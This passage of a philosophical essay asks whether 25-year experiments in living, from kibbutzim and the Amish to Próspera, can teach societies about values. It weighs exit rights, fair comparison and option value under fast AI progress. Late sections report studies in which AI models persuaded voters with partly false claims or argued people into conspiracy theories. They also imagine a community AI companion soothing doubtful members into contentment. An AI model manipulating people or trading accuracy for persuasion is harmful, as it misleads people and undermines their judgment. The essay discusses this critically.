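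By 2004 only about 15 percent of kibbutzim still shared income fully. Most let members keep part of what they earned, so the kibbutz survived mainly by dropping the rule that made it such an interesting experiment. Observers disagree about why this happened. Abramitzky stresses the pull of higher wages outside, along with debt and fading ideology. Klein (2025), a student conference paper, mainly blames the loss of subsidies that Israel had paid while it wanted settlements on its frontiers. These accounts explain why equal sharing became hard to sustain, but they don't settle whether it was a good way to live.

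The kibbutzim did produce a clear result about children sleeping apart from their parents. In most kibbutzim, children used to sleep in a children's house. In 1994 the psychologist Abraham Sagi and colleagues reported that 48 percent of the infants they studied who slept there were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 80 percent of kibbutz infants who slept at home. By the end of the 1990s the practice had almost disappeared. Many of the parents who ended it had grown up in children's houses themselves, and it took the kibbutzim two generations to get this evidence from people who knew the arrangement as both children and parents.

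### Freedom to leave and what it costs

The freedom to leave protects people from bad communities, but the kibbutz had to make leaving expensive to stay together, and the members who most wanted to leave bore the cost. Anyone who wants communities to last 25 years therefore has to decide how much those communities may pressure members to stay.

Robert Nozick's framework, the "meta-utopia" that MacAskill cites, depends on the right to leave. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued that a community could do what a state could not, such as ban private property or books, because its members had agreed to the ban and could go elsewhere. He thought nobody was clever enough to design the best society, so he relied on a filter in which people try out communities and abandon or change the ones they dislike. The communities that remain should improve over time.

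The filter works only if departures are informative, as those of runaway slaves were. When nobody leaves a community, members may be happy there, or they may be staying because they would lose their house if they left. Barriers to exit therefore trap unhappy members and make it harder for outsiders to learn anything from the fact that people stay.

Nozick knew that in real life, unlike in his model, moving is expensive and some communities would try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. He was most uneasy about children. He thought somebody must ensure that they learn what other lives are available, but their parents might feel strongly that they shouldn't hear about a community of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away.

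The political theorist Chandran Kukathas accepts more of the drawbacks. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he describes a good society as a collection of separate communities, none with the authority to reform the others. Members must be free to leave their community, and there must be a wider society to receive them. Kukathas thinks people can be free to leave even if they would lose a great deal by going. He would tolerate communities that treat some members badly, because he distrusts any state with enough power to correct them. That distrust resembles Hanson's worry that whoever polices a long reflection could cause lock-in.

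In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled on whether men expelled from a Hutterite colony could claim a share of its assets. Hutterites are Christians who hold all property in common. The men had worked for the colony for years and were expelled for joining another church. The court rejected their claim. A ruling for the men might have forced other colonies to sell land whenever members left, and the Hutterites, who have lived communally on and off since the sixteenth century, might not have survived that. But a Hutterite who comes to doubt his faith at fifty now knows that if he leaves, he could have almost nothing to live on.

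In "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (2002), the feminist political philosopher Susan Okin replied to defenders of exit rights that the people with the most reason to leave a community are often the least able to. In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry younger and grow up hearing that a woman's place is to obey. By the time a woman is legally free to leave, she may have several children, no way to earn money and no friends outside the community. She may also love her religion and her family, and Okin thought she should not have to give them up to be treated fairly.

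Okin's objection is especially serious for the argument from learning. A 25-year trial is valuable largely because it shows how children turn out, and the children never volunteered. Mill's liberty to experiment was for adults. Defenders can correctly reply that every child, including those in ordinary suburbs, grows up in a way of life he or she did not choose. But this supports trials only where children can really leave when they grow up. Leaving requires an education that equips them for life outside, and some communities would not survive if they provided it.

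A fund outside the community could ease part of the dilemma. If the wider society gave every leaver money for housing and training, the Hutterites could keep their land and the doubter could start again. Departures would also become better evidence, since fewer people would stay only because they could not afford to go. But the fund would speed up the loss of skilled members that Abramitzky found. Some communities that might otherwise have lasted would break up, and people would have to accept this in order to protect members.

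### Residents as laboratory subjects

Critics of charter cities object that the founders treat residents as laboratory subjects. Medical researchers must explain the risks to their subjects, get consent and let them withdraw at any time without penalty. An adult who moves to a charter city has given some consent, but may have sold a house to get there and may depend on the city for work. If the courts turn out to be bad, such a resident can leave only by giving up a home and a job. And a poor migrant with no better offer has consented less freely than a rich one who came for the adventure.

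Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, defends new cities against such complaints and against the charge that they are neo-colonial. In *Let a thousand societies bloom*, Buterin (2025) argues that when powerful people want to put an ideology into practice, it is safest to let them build something small and see who comes. He fears that they might otherwise take over a national government and impose their ideas on everyone at once.

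This is convincing as a comparison between a small voluntary trial and a large compulsory one, but less so when applied to the trial's neighbors, who did not agree to it. A new city can raise local rents, use the water supply or acquire political influence. Buterin concedes that founders should do more to find out what local people want before a backlash comes.

### A 25-year trial in a fast decade

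Owen would have recognized the difficulties described so far, but AI may add one that he did not face. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Its illustration compresses the last century into a decade, so that the Second World War lasts about seven months and the first moon landing comes less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific.

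They expect AI to speed up mathematics more than drug development, which needs slow experiments, and they think human learning is hard to speed up at all. They suggest that people would experience this as if the last century's technology had arrived while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They conclude that the usual way institutions learn, by trial and error over human lifetimes, will be too slow.

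Suppose a community starts a 25-year trial just as such a decade begins, and technology then returns to its old pace. By the time the first children are adults, the world will have changed as much as it would have in 115 years at the old rate. The community would be reporting on a trial that began in conditions as remote as those of 1911 are in 2026. If a result stayed useful for only 25 years' worth of change, a trial during the fast decade would have two and a half years to produce it, which is about as long as New Harmony lasted.

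Some proposals would slow AI down, but on a very different scale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable and proposes speed limits instead. He recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using an advanced model to help build its successors, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial".

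Twenty-five years is about 100 times as long as a 90-day wait and 650 times as long as a 14-day one. Amodei wants these waits to stop AI systems from improving themselves faster than people can check them, and weeks may help with that. But the waits AI companies are considering are far too short for the argument from learning. Even if a 90-day wait were repeated with every generation of models, it would take about 100 generations to add up to one 25-year trial.

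Lifland (2026) argues for a longer delay in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slowdown, probably with China's agreement because the American lead is too short. A slowdown that long could leave room for at least the early years of a trial. But Lifland's reason for delay is that nobody yet knows how to make superintelligent AI safe. If researchers solved that problem in five years, his case for going slowly would weaken when the first children in a new community were only starting school.

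Some results would remain useful despite fast change. Infants in the 2050s will probably still need someone to comfort them at night, so the lesson of the children's houses should hold. Lessons about jealousy, loneliness and power may last too, but lessons about earning a living could be out of date before a community has finished learning them. A community that kept its members' loyalty through a decade of fast change would also have passed a harder test than it could have faced in stable surroundings, although it would be difficult to tell which of its rules had kept them loyal.

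### Choosing which technology to let in

A community might keep its own conditions steady even if the outside world changes. The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people in North America, have done this better than almost anyone. Each local congregation decides which technology its members may use, based mainly on how it would affect family and community. Many Amish people will ride in a car but not own one. In the early twentieth century, congregations in Pennsylvania banned telephones from the home, but later let neighbors share one in a shed at the end of a lane. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), Kevin Kelly describes how a bishop may let one member try a new device while the others watch its effects, provided the member is ready to give it up.

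The Amish have also partly avoided the exit dilemma by baptizing people as adults, usually around the age of 20. People who leave before baptism can generally keep in touch with their families, while those who leave afterward face shunning. Even so, more than four in five stay, and large families double the population about every 20 years. Okin's worry still applies, since Amish children usually leave school at about 14, which the US Supreme Court allowed in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). An 18-year-old who has no high school diploma and knows few outsiders has less of a choice than the baptism rule suggests.

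Other communities probably could not copy the Amish way of deciding on new technology during an AI transition. Amish congregations could take years to decide whether to accept the telephone because inventions came slowly. If inventions came ten times as fast, they would have to make ten times as many decisions or refuse nearly everything. They also cannot control land prices. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, expensive farmland has already pushed many Amish families into carpentry and small business, and AI could undercut those trades too.

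A community that shuts AI out also tests life without AI. Such a community is valuable both to its members and as a comparison for everyone else. But people cannot learn from it how to live when machines do most of the work, which may be what they most need to know.

### Communities that need not earn their keep

AI might also remove the most common reason communities fail. New Harmony could not get its members to do enough work, and the kibbutzim could not match outside wages. If AI systems did nearly all paid work and everyone received a share of the proceeds, a commune could survive even if it farmed badly, and an engineer would have no salary to gain by leaving. Communities could also use the money to buy land, which seems to help modern communes survive.

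If the money went to the community as a whole, leaving would cost members as much as it did on the kibbutz. If each person received it and could take it elsewhere, members could afford to leave, and outsiders could learn something about the community from those who chose to stay. Whoever pays could also set conditions, as Owen's partners did, or stop paying. If Klein is right about the kibbutz, communities that rely on a subsidy are in trouble when a government loses interest in them.

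It is also unclear what would hold such a community together. Sosis and Bressler treat shared work as the problem every commune has to solve. If machines did the work, members would lose their main cause of quarrels but would also need one another less. Communes so far provide little evidence about which effect would be stronger, because in nearly all of them members had to work to eat.

### Pop-up cities and Próspera

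Buterin tried out some of his own ideas in 2023, when he brought about 200 people to Montenegro to live together for two months in Zuzalu, a "popup city". He thinks two months was long enough to feel like ordinary life, whereas a week feels like a break from it. Many similar gatherings followed, and he noticed that they tended to become shorter, smaller and more alike, until they were almost conferences.

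Interest in new forms of government also faded. When a gathering lasts 30 days, anyone who dislikes how the organizers run it can start another, as happened when one offshoot, Vitalia, split in two. These gatherings were Nozick's framework with almost no barriers to exit, and they produced very little that anyone could study over a generation.

Buterin now wants such groups to have permanent homes. He admires Longyearbyen, a Norwegian Arctic town whose 2,600 people support a hospital, a school and about ten restaurants. A town that size has roughly 26 people for each year of age, so a child would have classmates. He doubts that 100 people are enough. Próspera, a semi-autonomous zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, had roughly that many when he visited, and he found one restaurant within walking distance of where he stayed.

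He shares Scott Alexander's hope that greater wealth will make custom-built communities cheaper, but he thinks they are also scarce because founding one is hard and rarely profitable. The Global Governance Programme's *Building and sustaining new network sovereignties*, a reply to his earlier writing, argues that communities working in the gaps between states will not be enough to challenge the existing order. But a community can be tested without challenging that order, as long as a state leaves it alone for long enough.

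Próspera has struggled to get legal stability. Its founders wanted to test unusual rules, including a system in which businesses buy liability insurance instead of following much ordinary regulation, and they relied on a Honduran law that promised decades of stability. The Honduran congress repealed the law in 2022, and Próspera's parent company responded that December with an international claim against Honduras for nearly $11 billion. In 2024 the country's supreme court ruled such zones unconstitutional.

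Buterin thinks host countries should be able to adjust a zone's privileges moderately, but not abolish the zone whenever the political mood changes. That seems a sensible compromise, although it gives up some stability. Hondurans elect a president every four years, so a 25-year trial in Honduras would have to survive at least seven presidential terms.

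## Whether ways of life can be compared fairly

Suppose Próspera lasts 25 years, and its residents end up richer and happier than other Hondurans. Its rules may be the reason. But its founders also brought in foreign money, and the people who moved there may already have been more ambitious than their neighbors. Or one of its early firms may have been lucky. Premise 4 requires that outsiders can tell these explanations apart, because copying a community's rules does little good if something else caused its success.

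### Four problems with social experiments

In *Social experimentation in an unjust world*, Barrett and Buchanan (2023) defend social experiments as a way to reduce uncertainty about how to reach goals and which goals are worth pursuing. But they also describe four problems, which they call the information, selection bias, uptake and risk problems.

The information problem is that people may not learn what they need to know from an experiment. Suppose a commune abolishes money, teaches its children at home and gives up meat, all in its first year. If it thrives, nobody can tell which change helped, or whether any of them would have helped alone. Barrett (2020), in *Social Reform in a Complex World*, gives a political example. Open borders and generous welfare might each make a country more just, but together they might make the welfare budget unsustainable. He adds that radical experiments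 are hard to interpret because so much changes at once, while the effects of small ones may not carry over to a whole society. He suggests that fairly modest changes on a fairly large scale can avoid both difficulties. This approach would suit a tax reform, but most experiments in living are both radical and small.

Barrett and Buchanan use "selection bias" to mean that people may never attempt the experiments that would teach them the most. Statisticians use the term for differences between the people who join a trial and those who don't. One reason people may not attempt these experiments is that many dislike experiments. Collins, in *Are randomised controlled trials ethical?*, quotes a summary of 16 studies with 5,873 participants, who often approved of giving everybody either of two untested policies but disapproved of a randomized test to find out which was better.

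The uptake problem arises when people do not make good use of what an experiment could teach them. From 1974 to 1979, the governments of Canada and Manitoba guaranteed a minimum income to residents of the town of Dauphin. They then lost interest and put the records into storage. Decades later, the economist Evelyn Forget examined the town's health data and found, in *The Town with No Poverty* (2011), that hospital stays had fallen 8.5 percent relative to a comparison group.

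Experiments can also do terrible harm. In the 1970s the Peoples Temple, an American religious movement that preached racial equality and socialism, built the settlement of Jonestown in the jungle of Guyana. Guards kept members from leaving. In November 1978 the group's leader, Jim Jones, ordered a mass suicide that many had no real chance to refuse. More than 900 people died, about a third of them children.

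Barrett and Buchanan argue that injustice can make all four problems worse, and the emancipation of slaves in the British Empire illustrates how. Edward Stanley, the colonial secretary, called it a "mighty experiment" when he introduced the resolution for it in May 1833, according to the historical publisher Readex. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million in compensation and paid the 800,000 slaves nothing, so it protected only the owners if the experiment failed. Planters and officials also had most of the say over which terms of labor anyone could try.

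They also largely chose the measure of success. In April 1853 the Westminster Review assessed Jamaica's condition in an article on three books, mostly by visitors, and two sets of parliamentary returns, one of them on sugar. It listed no work by a freed person. The historian Jim Handy, in *Jamaican Peasants in Slavery, Semi-slavery and Freedom*, writes that people often cited Jamaica as an example of the calamitous results of a prosperous peasantry. Former slaves had become successful small farmers, and critics counted this as evidence against the experiment.

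Barrett and Buchanan warn that experimentation may even make a severely unjust society worse. They still don't recommend giving it up, but advise expecting less of it and remedying the injustices that spoil it. This seems to require people to know what justice is before they experiment to find out. In an earlier paper, Barrett answers a similar objection by saying that people can correct particular faults without a picture of the ideal society. His examples are institutions that change to suit the rich and powerful, and observers who give some people's opinions too much weight. His answer is reasonable for the worst faults. A Calvinist and a hedonist could agree that sugar output was a bad measure of how freed people lived, though they would probably disagree about what to measure instead.

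### Campbell's experimenting society

The American psychologist Donald Campbell addressed the practical side of these problems in *Methods for the Experimenting Society*, a paper he wrote for talks in 1971. He imagined a society that would try out solutions vigorously, evaluate them honestly and abandon the ones that failed. Its regions would try different things and check any discovery they borrowed from one another. He thought no country was yet organized to do this. He wanted social scientists to serve such a society by reporting what a reform had done and leaving the political process to judge it. He also wanted them to be the first to say so if the idea proved unworkable.

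Campbell worried most about who takes part. People who join a monastery differ from people who don't, so their contentment may come from their temperament rather than the monastery. He proposed using a lottery when a program has too few places for everyone eligible, so that organizers can compare the people they invite with those they don't. But some people decline. In one study he cites, researchers offered a lawyer to randomly chosen juveniles who had been arrested, and only 60 percent accepted. Comparing those who accepted with everyone who wasn't invited would have confused the lawyer's effect with existing differences between the two groups.

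Suppose 1,000 people apply to a new community, which invites 500 of them by lottery, and 300 move in. Ten years later, the members rate their lives at 7.5 out of 10 on average. All 500 invited people, including those who declined, average 6.6, and the people without invitations average 6. Since the lottery made the invited and uninvited groups alike at the start, invitations raised ratings by 0.6 points on average. If invitations affected only the 60 percent who moved in, the community added 0.6 / 0.6, or 1 point, to their ratings. The other half point of the gap between members and uninvited people exists because the members were happier people anyway. Campbell regarded the way decliners dilute the measured effect as an unsolved problem, and the economist Howard Bloom published the correction in 1984.

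In the 1990s, the US government ran a test of this kind called Moving to Opportunity, which held a lottery among about 4,600 families in public housing and offered some of them vouchers to move to less poor neighborhoods. Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, found that children who moved before they were 13 earned 31 percent more in their mid-twenties as a result. Older children gained nothing and may have lost. Earlier evaluations had missed the benefit because the youngest children had not grown up yet. So fair comparison is possible even for something as broad as where a family lives, although this one took more than 15 years and used earnings, an outcome that is easy to count.

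A lottery among applicants to a monastery shows how monastic life affects people who want to be monks, but shows little about how it would affect a hedonist. People who lose the lottery may be unhappy partly because they lost. The lottery may also change the community itself. Strict religious communes seem to last because they admit only committed members, and they might fall apart if they had to admit whoever won.

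Campbell admitted that researchers can run the cleanest experiments in prisons and armies, where they control everyone, but he thought people should know that they are in an experiment and agree to it, even if this makes the results less certain. Many people objected even to open lotteries. When the University of Illinois chose among well-qualified applicants at random, newspapers across the country condemned it. Campbell found this irrational, since officials who rely on their own flawed judgment play God at least as much as those who draw lots, but he suspected that such feelings might contain some truth.

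Where no lottery is possible, researchers usually compare members with similar outsiders and adjust for differences in background. Campbell distrusted these adjustments. He and a colleague criticized a large evaluation of Head Start, a preschool program for poor children, because it compared children in the program with children from generally better-off families. The measures of background were imperfect, so the adjustment removed only part of the gap between the groups, and the program could have looked harmful even if it did nothing. He proposed a check that would work just as well for communes, which is to apply the same adjustment to two groups of outsiders from different backgrounds and see whether the difference between them disappears. If it doesn't, researchers should not trust the adjustment when they compare outsiders with members.

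People who leave can also bias the comparison. Campbell describes a study of an educational program in which researchers lost touch with 21 percent of the participants and 37 percent of the comparison group. A commune would probably lose touch with its unhappiest former members first, and a survey of those who remained would make it look better than it was.

Campbell also expected measures to become less reliable once decisions depended on them. Records that nobody reads may be fairly accurate, but officials who know that their budget depends on a number have a reason to make it look better. Advocates make this worse when they exaggerate what a reform will achieve to get it adopted, because an honest evaluation then threatens them. Founders of communities often promise a great deal, so they face the same temptation to distort the results. Campbell wanted independent agencies to collect the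 data and the people who used a service to judge it, with immediate access to all the results.

He thought that successful experimentation would make capitalist and communist countries more alike, because people everywhere share some preferences about how to live. If he was right, comparing ways of life fairly would gradually eliminate the variety that makes comparison useful. Mill might not have minded, since he wanted the best practices to become customs, but people would still have to keep trying new practices.

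### Why results shrink when others copy them

Programs that work in small trials often work less well when governments adopt them widely. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Tessa Bold and colleagues (2018) report on a trial that gave schools extra teachers on short-term contracts. Pupils' test scores rose by 0.18 standard deviations where a charity ran the program, but did not improve where the government ran it.

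A program that works on a small scale can also run short of capable people as it expands. An experiment in Tennessee in the 1980s found that young children learned more in small classes, and California began cutting class sizes statewide in 1996. Its schools suddenly needed thousands more teachers, and within about two years the share of early-grade teachers without full credentials rose from roughly 2 percent to more than 12 percent. Likewise, a first commune may have an exceptional founder and members who have dreamed of the life for years, but the fiftieth will have to rely on ordinary people.

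In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos examined trials of nudges, which are small changes in how officials present a choice. In trials published in academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who did what officials hoped by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials by two organizations that run nudges for American governments, covering 23 million people, the average was 1.4 points. Much of the gap arose because journals mostly published the striking results.

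People who hear only about the most successful communities will be misled in the same way. In the earlier example of 100 ways of life, the true worth of each had a standard deviation of 1. Suppose luck adds an independent error of the same size to each measured result. The way of life that looks best then scores 3.55 on average, but half of its lead is luck, so its true worth, and what communities that copy it should expect, averages only 1.77. It is still a good choice, and a second trial with different people would show roughly how much of the first result was luck.

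Small trials can also make a way of life look worse than it is. A day of rest is much easier to keep when the shops are shut and friends are free. A family that tries it alone may wrongly conclude that it is a nuisance.

### Success in competition and moral worth

Campbell wanted people to study results and judge them. Barrett distinguishes this kind of learning from selection, in which successful arrangements persist and failed ones disappear. Selection can correct mistakes that nobody predicted. Voters can select by keeping some reforms and repealing others, or places can try different rules at the same time and compete for adherents. Barrett thinks societies need both, though people disagree about which matters more.

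The Austrian-British economist Friedrich Hayek put great trust in selection. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he argued that nobody knows enough to design a good society, because the knowledge required is scattered among millions of people. Useful practices spread because people imitate those who do well, and because groups that follow such practices prosper. A town whose merchants keep their promises to strangers will attract more trade than a town of cheats, even if the merchants are honest only because they believe God punishes liars. Selection can favor honesty without anyone understanding why it works, which is an advantage over Campbell's approach, since researchers might never think to measure trust between strangers.

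But selection favors whatever helps a practice spread, whether or not the practice is good. In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), Hayek denied that traditions are good just because they have survived, and pointed out that cockroaches have survived too. On his account, the success of a practice shows that it helped a group survive or grow in the conditions of the time, though it may have made many members miserable.

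In the passages that Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, MacAskill lists several ways a culture can gain ground, including conquest, immigration, population growth and thriving in new environments. A culture can spread in any of these ways without anyone judging that its members live better. For example, if the Amish kept doubling every 20 years, their present 400,000 would become about 410 million in two centuries. Most of that growth would come from large families, which would be no evidence that their life is best. Most young Amish adults choose to be baptized, which is better evidence, although their limited schooling weakens it. Anderson's proposal to judge moral change by the process behind it gives the same result.

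Wealth is harder to dismiss, because it pays for medicine and schools, and most ways of life have some use for it. Reason's reviewer argues that the great improvements in health, wealth and morals came only after the rise of free speech, open markets, secure property and religious tolerance. If so, economic growth and moral progress may have some of the same causes. But science and industry spread in the same centuries, so the comparison cannot separate their effects from those of liberal institutions. Atlantic slavery also expanded along with commerce before reformers ended it.

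Mill would have objected to using economic growth as the measure. Liberty Matters' *Mill and Experimentation* (2015) quotes his remark that he was "not charmed" by the idea that struggling to get on is the normal state of human beings. He thought the trampling and elbowing in his own society were unpleasant symptoms of one phase of industrial progress. A community whose members work 20 hours a week and spend the rest of their time with friends would rank lower on output than one that works longer hours, but it might well be the better place to live.

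Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values, which is a problem for MacAskill. If wealth, fashion and power caused most of the change, the popularity of liberal values today is weak evidence that people compared them with the alternatives and found them better. Hanson also suspects that many people who want to restrain competition think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose. That is a fair warning to anyone who discounts only the victories they dislike, but it doesn't make winning a sign of worth. His doubt about deliberation suggests that values have rarely won in a way that would count as evidence of their worth.

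Migration is imperfect evidence of which way of life people prefer. A woman who leaves a close village for a rich but lonely city has shown that she prefers the city with its wages. She might have preferred the village if it had paid as well. Outsiders would have to know how much the money mattered to her before they could use her choice to compare the two ways of life.

### Unequal access to AI

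AI could widen such differences in wealth between communities. Members of a new community founded by shareholders in an AI company could have excellent medical advice, tutors for every child and no need to work. They would probably be healthier and better educated than people in a poorer new community, whatever they believed about the good life.

AI use is already uneven. Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 reported that people in Israel used its AI model Claude about seven times as much as the country's working-age population would predict, while people in Nigeria used it about a fifth of the predicted amount. Giving everyone the same tools might not even out the benefits. Nicholas Otis and colleagues offered an AI adviser to small business owners in Kenya (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, 2023). Owners who had been doing well improved their results,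 while those who had been struggling did worse.

Suppose unequal access to AI widens differences in advantage until their variance is three times the variance in true worth. This less fair test would raise the average score of the best-looking of 100 ways of life from 3.55 to 5.02, but lower its average true worth from 1.77 to 1.25. Luck tends to average out when others repeat a trial, but a rich community keeps its advantage when it repeats its own.

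Hayek would have seen a benefit in this inequality. He argued that the rich pay for experiments with new styles of living, which later become cheap enough for everyone. Early cars and air travel support his argument. If AI services become cheap quickly, a rich community that learns how to live well without work could teach poorer ones something they will soon need to know. This is a good defense of letting rich people go first, but it doesn't help us compare their way of life with a poorer community's until the poorer one has had the same advantages.

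### Persuading the judges

Even a well-run trial of a way of life is of little use if the people judging it can be talked into misreading it. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for one of the leading candidates before three national elections. In the United States (2,306 participants), a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, while a model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. Opposing voters moved around 10 points in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118). The models persuaded people mainly by offering facts and evidence, though some of it was inaccurate.

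Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran much larger experiments for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue added up to 27 percent. Tailoring arguments to the individual had much less effect. A model set up to persuade as strongly as possible moved people's views by 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at first. When the researchers followed up on some of the conversations a month later, over a third of the effect remained. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and about 30 percent of the most persuasive model's checkable claims were wrong.

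Persuasion would be less worrying if it worked better for true claims. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. GPT-4o without its usual safeguards was as good at convincing them of the theory as at talking them out of it, and the standard version had similar effects. Instructing the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to convince people of the false theory, and a later corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief.

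These experiments probably overstate what happens in daily life, since researchers paid people to hold conversations they might otherwise have avoided. Rival communities could also use AI against each other, which would cancel out some of the effects. A person who changes her mind because an AI system told her something true has learned something. But people judging a distant community would know far less about it than voters know about a presidential candidate, and they could not easily check what life there is like, so they would find it harder to resist a selective account.

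The same methods could work on members. An AI companion run by the community might talk a doubtful member into contentment every evening. Outsiders could then learn very little from her report that she was happy, much as they learn little from the contentment of people who have adapted to having no alternative. They would find this hard to detect, because she might be sincere.

### How AI could make comparison fairer

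AI could also remove some of the obstacles that Campbell faced. Surveys in 1971 were expensive, and many poor people resented researchers who asked intrusive questions and never reported back. An AI interviewer like the one Park and colleagues used could ask every member of a town of 2,600 about life there once a year, in any language, and could also ask the people who had left. Members would speak freely only if they trusted that nobody in the town could read their answers.

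AI systems could then help outsiders use what the interviews revealed. A teenager in a closed community could ask what life is like in a dozen others and get an answer in words she understands. An earlier study by Costello and two colleagues, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), found that conversations with an AI model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. AI's ability to change beliefs, which threatens the judges, could therefore also correct their mistakes. Whether it does depends largely on who instructs the system, as the outcome did when researchers told Claude Code which conclusion to look for.

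A fair test of a way of life would need most of the following:

- Adults join freely, and a lottery decides who gets in when there are too few places.
- The communities under comparison have similar money and similar access to AI, or researchers record the differences.
- Founders and critics write down beforehand what they would count as success and failure.
- An independent body keeps the records, follows up the people who leave and interviews members and their grown children in private.
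- Several groups with different values interpret the results, using different AI systems, and members take part.
- Other people repeat the trial elsewhere before anyone adopts the way of life widely.
- AI systems that discuss the results with the public are not trained to favor any community, and people can check their claims.

No real community is likely to meet all of these conditions, and some of them conflict with the way of life being tested. Interviewing hermits every year, for example, makes them less isolated. If a fund gives every community the same income, nobody learns which ones could have supported themselves.

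Unfair conditions make some results less informative than others, however. When a community has money, good AI and eager members, its success is weak evidence for its way of life, because those advantages could explain it. But if most of its members leave anyway, outsiders have a strong reason not to copy it. Likewise, a poor community that keeps its members, even though they know of richer places and could afford to move, provides stronger evidence for its way of life than a rich community that keeps its members.

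## Whether mistakes can be undone and options kept open

A trial that takes 25 years is useful only if people can still act on the result when it arrives. Premise 5 is that society can keep its options open until then without unacceptable losses. Whether this is true depends on how much people are likely to learn, how much they lose by waiting, and whether anyone else makes the choice first.

### What waiting is worth

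In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied decisions about whether to preserve land or develop it. An owner who preserves a valley this year can still build a dam there next year, but nobody can turn a reservoir back into the same valley. If she expects to know more next year about what the wilderness is worth, she has a reason to wait, called option value, that a comparison of average benefits leaves out.

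Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduces the idea to a short formula. Let *A* and *B* be the uncertain values of two choices, and let E stand for the average over everything that might turn out to be true:

Option value = E[max(*A*, *B*)] − max(E[*A*], E[*B*])

The first term is the average result for someone who learns the facts before choosing, and the second is the average result for someone who chooses now. The difference is never negative, because a person who learns more can always stick to her original choice, and it is zero if nothing she learns would change her mind. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, ignored this and used averages.

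Suppose a society has to choose between two permanent constitutions. Plan A is worth 100 if people flourish under it and 20 if they don't, with equal chances. Plan B is worth 50 either way. If the society has to choose today, it should choose A, which is worth 60 on average. If it can wait until a trial community has shown for certain whether people flourish under A, it will choose A half the time and get 100, and choose B the other half and get 50. That averages 75, which is 15 more than it would get by choosing today.

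No real trial is that reliable. Suppose this one is right 70 percent of the time. After a favorable result, A is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20, or 76. After an unfavorable one, A is worth only 44, so the society chooses B and gets 50. The two results are equally likely, so the average is 63, a gain of only 3. If the trial is right less than 62.5 percent of the time, A looks better than B even after an unfavorable result, so the trial never changes the choice and the society gains nothing by waiting for it.

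The society must subtract what it loses in the meantime. Cures and wealth arrive later, and a rival power might impose its own plan before the trial ends. Suppose the rival's plan would be worth 20. The last two columns of the table give the most that the society should accept of each danger if the other were absent:

| How often the trial is right | Average value after waiting | Gain from waiting | Highest acceptable cost per year of a 25-year delay | Highest acceptable chance of losing the choice |
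|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75 | 15 | 0.60 | 27% |
| 80% | 67 | 7 | 0.28 | 15% |
| 70% | 63 | 3 | 0.12 | 7% |
| 62.5% | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Together, the two dangers quickly erase the gain from waiting. With a trial that is right 80 percent of the time, a total loss of 4 from delay and a 5 percent chance of losing the choice, waiting is worth 60.65, barely more than committing now. If that chance rises to 10 percent, waiting is worth 58.3, and the society should commit at once.

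Premise 5 depends heavily on how reliable experiments in living are, and luck, money and eager volunteers can all distort their results. OECD's *Quasi-option value* adds that delay has no benefit when it cannot help people learn more. If people have to live a way of life to learn what it is worth, a pause in which nobody tried anything new would have all the drawbacks of waiting and few of its benefits.

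Option value may also be a minor part of the decision. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified somewhat more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. People who disagree about waiting for AI may likewise disagree mostly about how much weight to give future generations.

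### Popper's case for small reforms

If the society could undo plan A, it would have much less reason to wait. It could adopt A, see how people fared and switch to B if they were miserable. Karl Popper built his political philosophy on this kind of correction. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he wanted reformers to change one institution at a time, address a specific problem such as unemployment and adjust the reform as its effects became clear.

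Popper contrasted this with utopian engineering, which tries to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. Nobody understands society well enough to foresee the effects of such a change, so the planners end up improvising, which Popper called "unplanned planning". They also run into the information problem that Barrett and Buchanan describe, because they change too many things at once. And a plan on this scale gives a few people great power, which they tend to use against the critics who could tell them it is failing.

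He valued democracy for a similar reason, though he did not think majorities were usually right. Elections let people remove bad rulers without bloodshed, so voters can reverse even a terrible choice of government.

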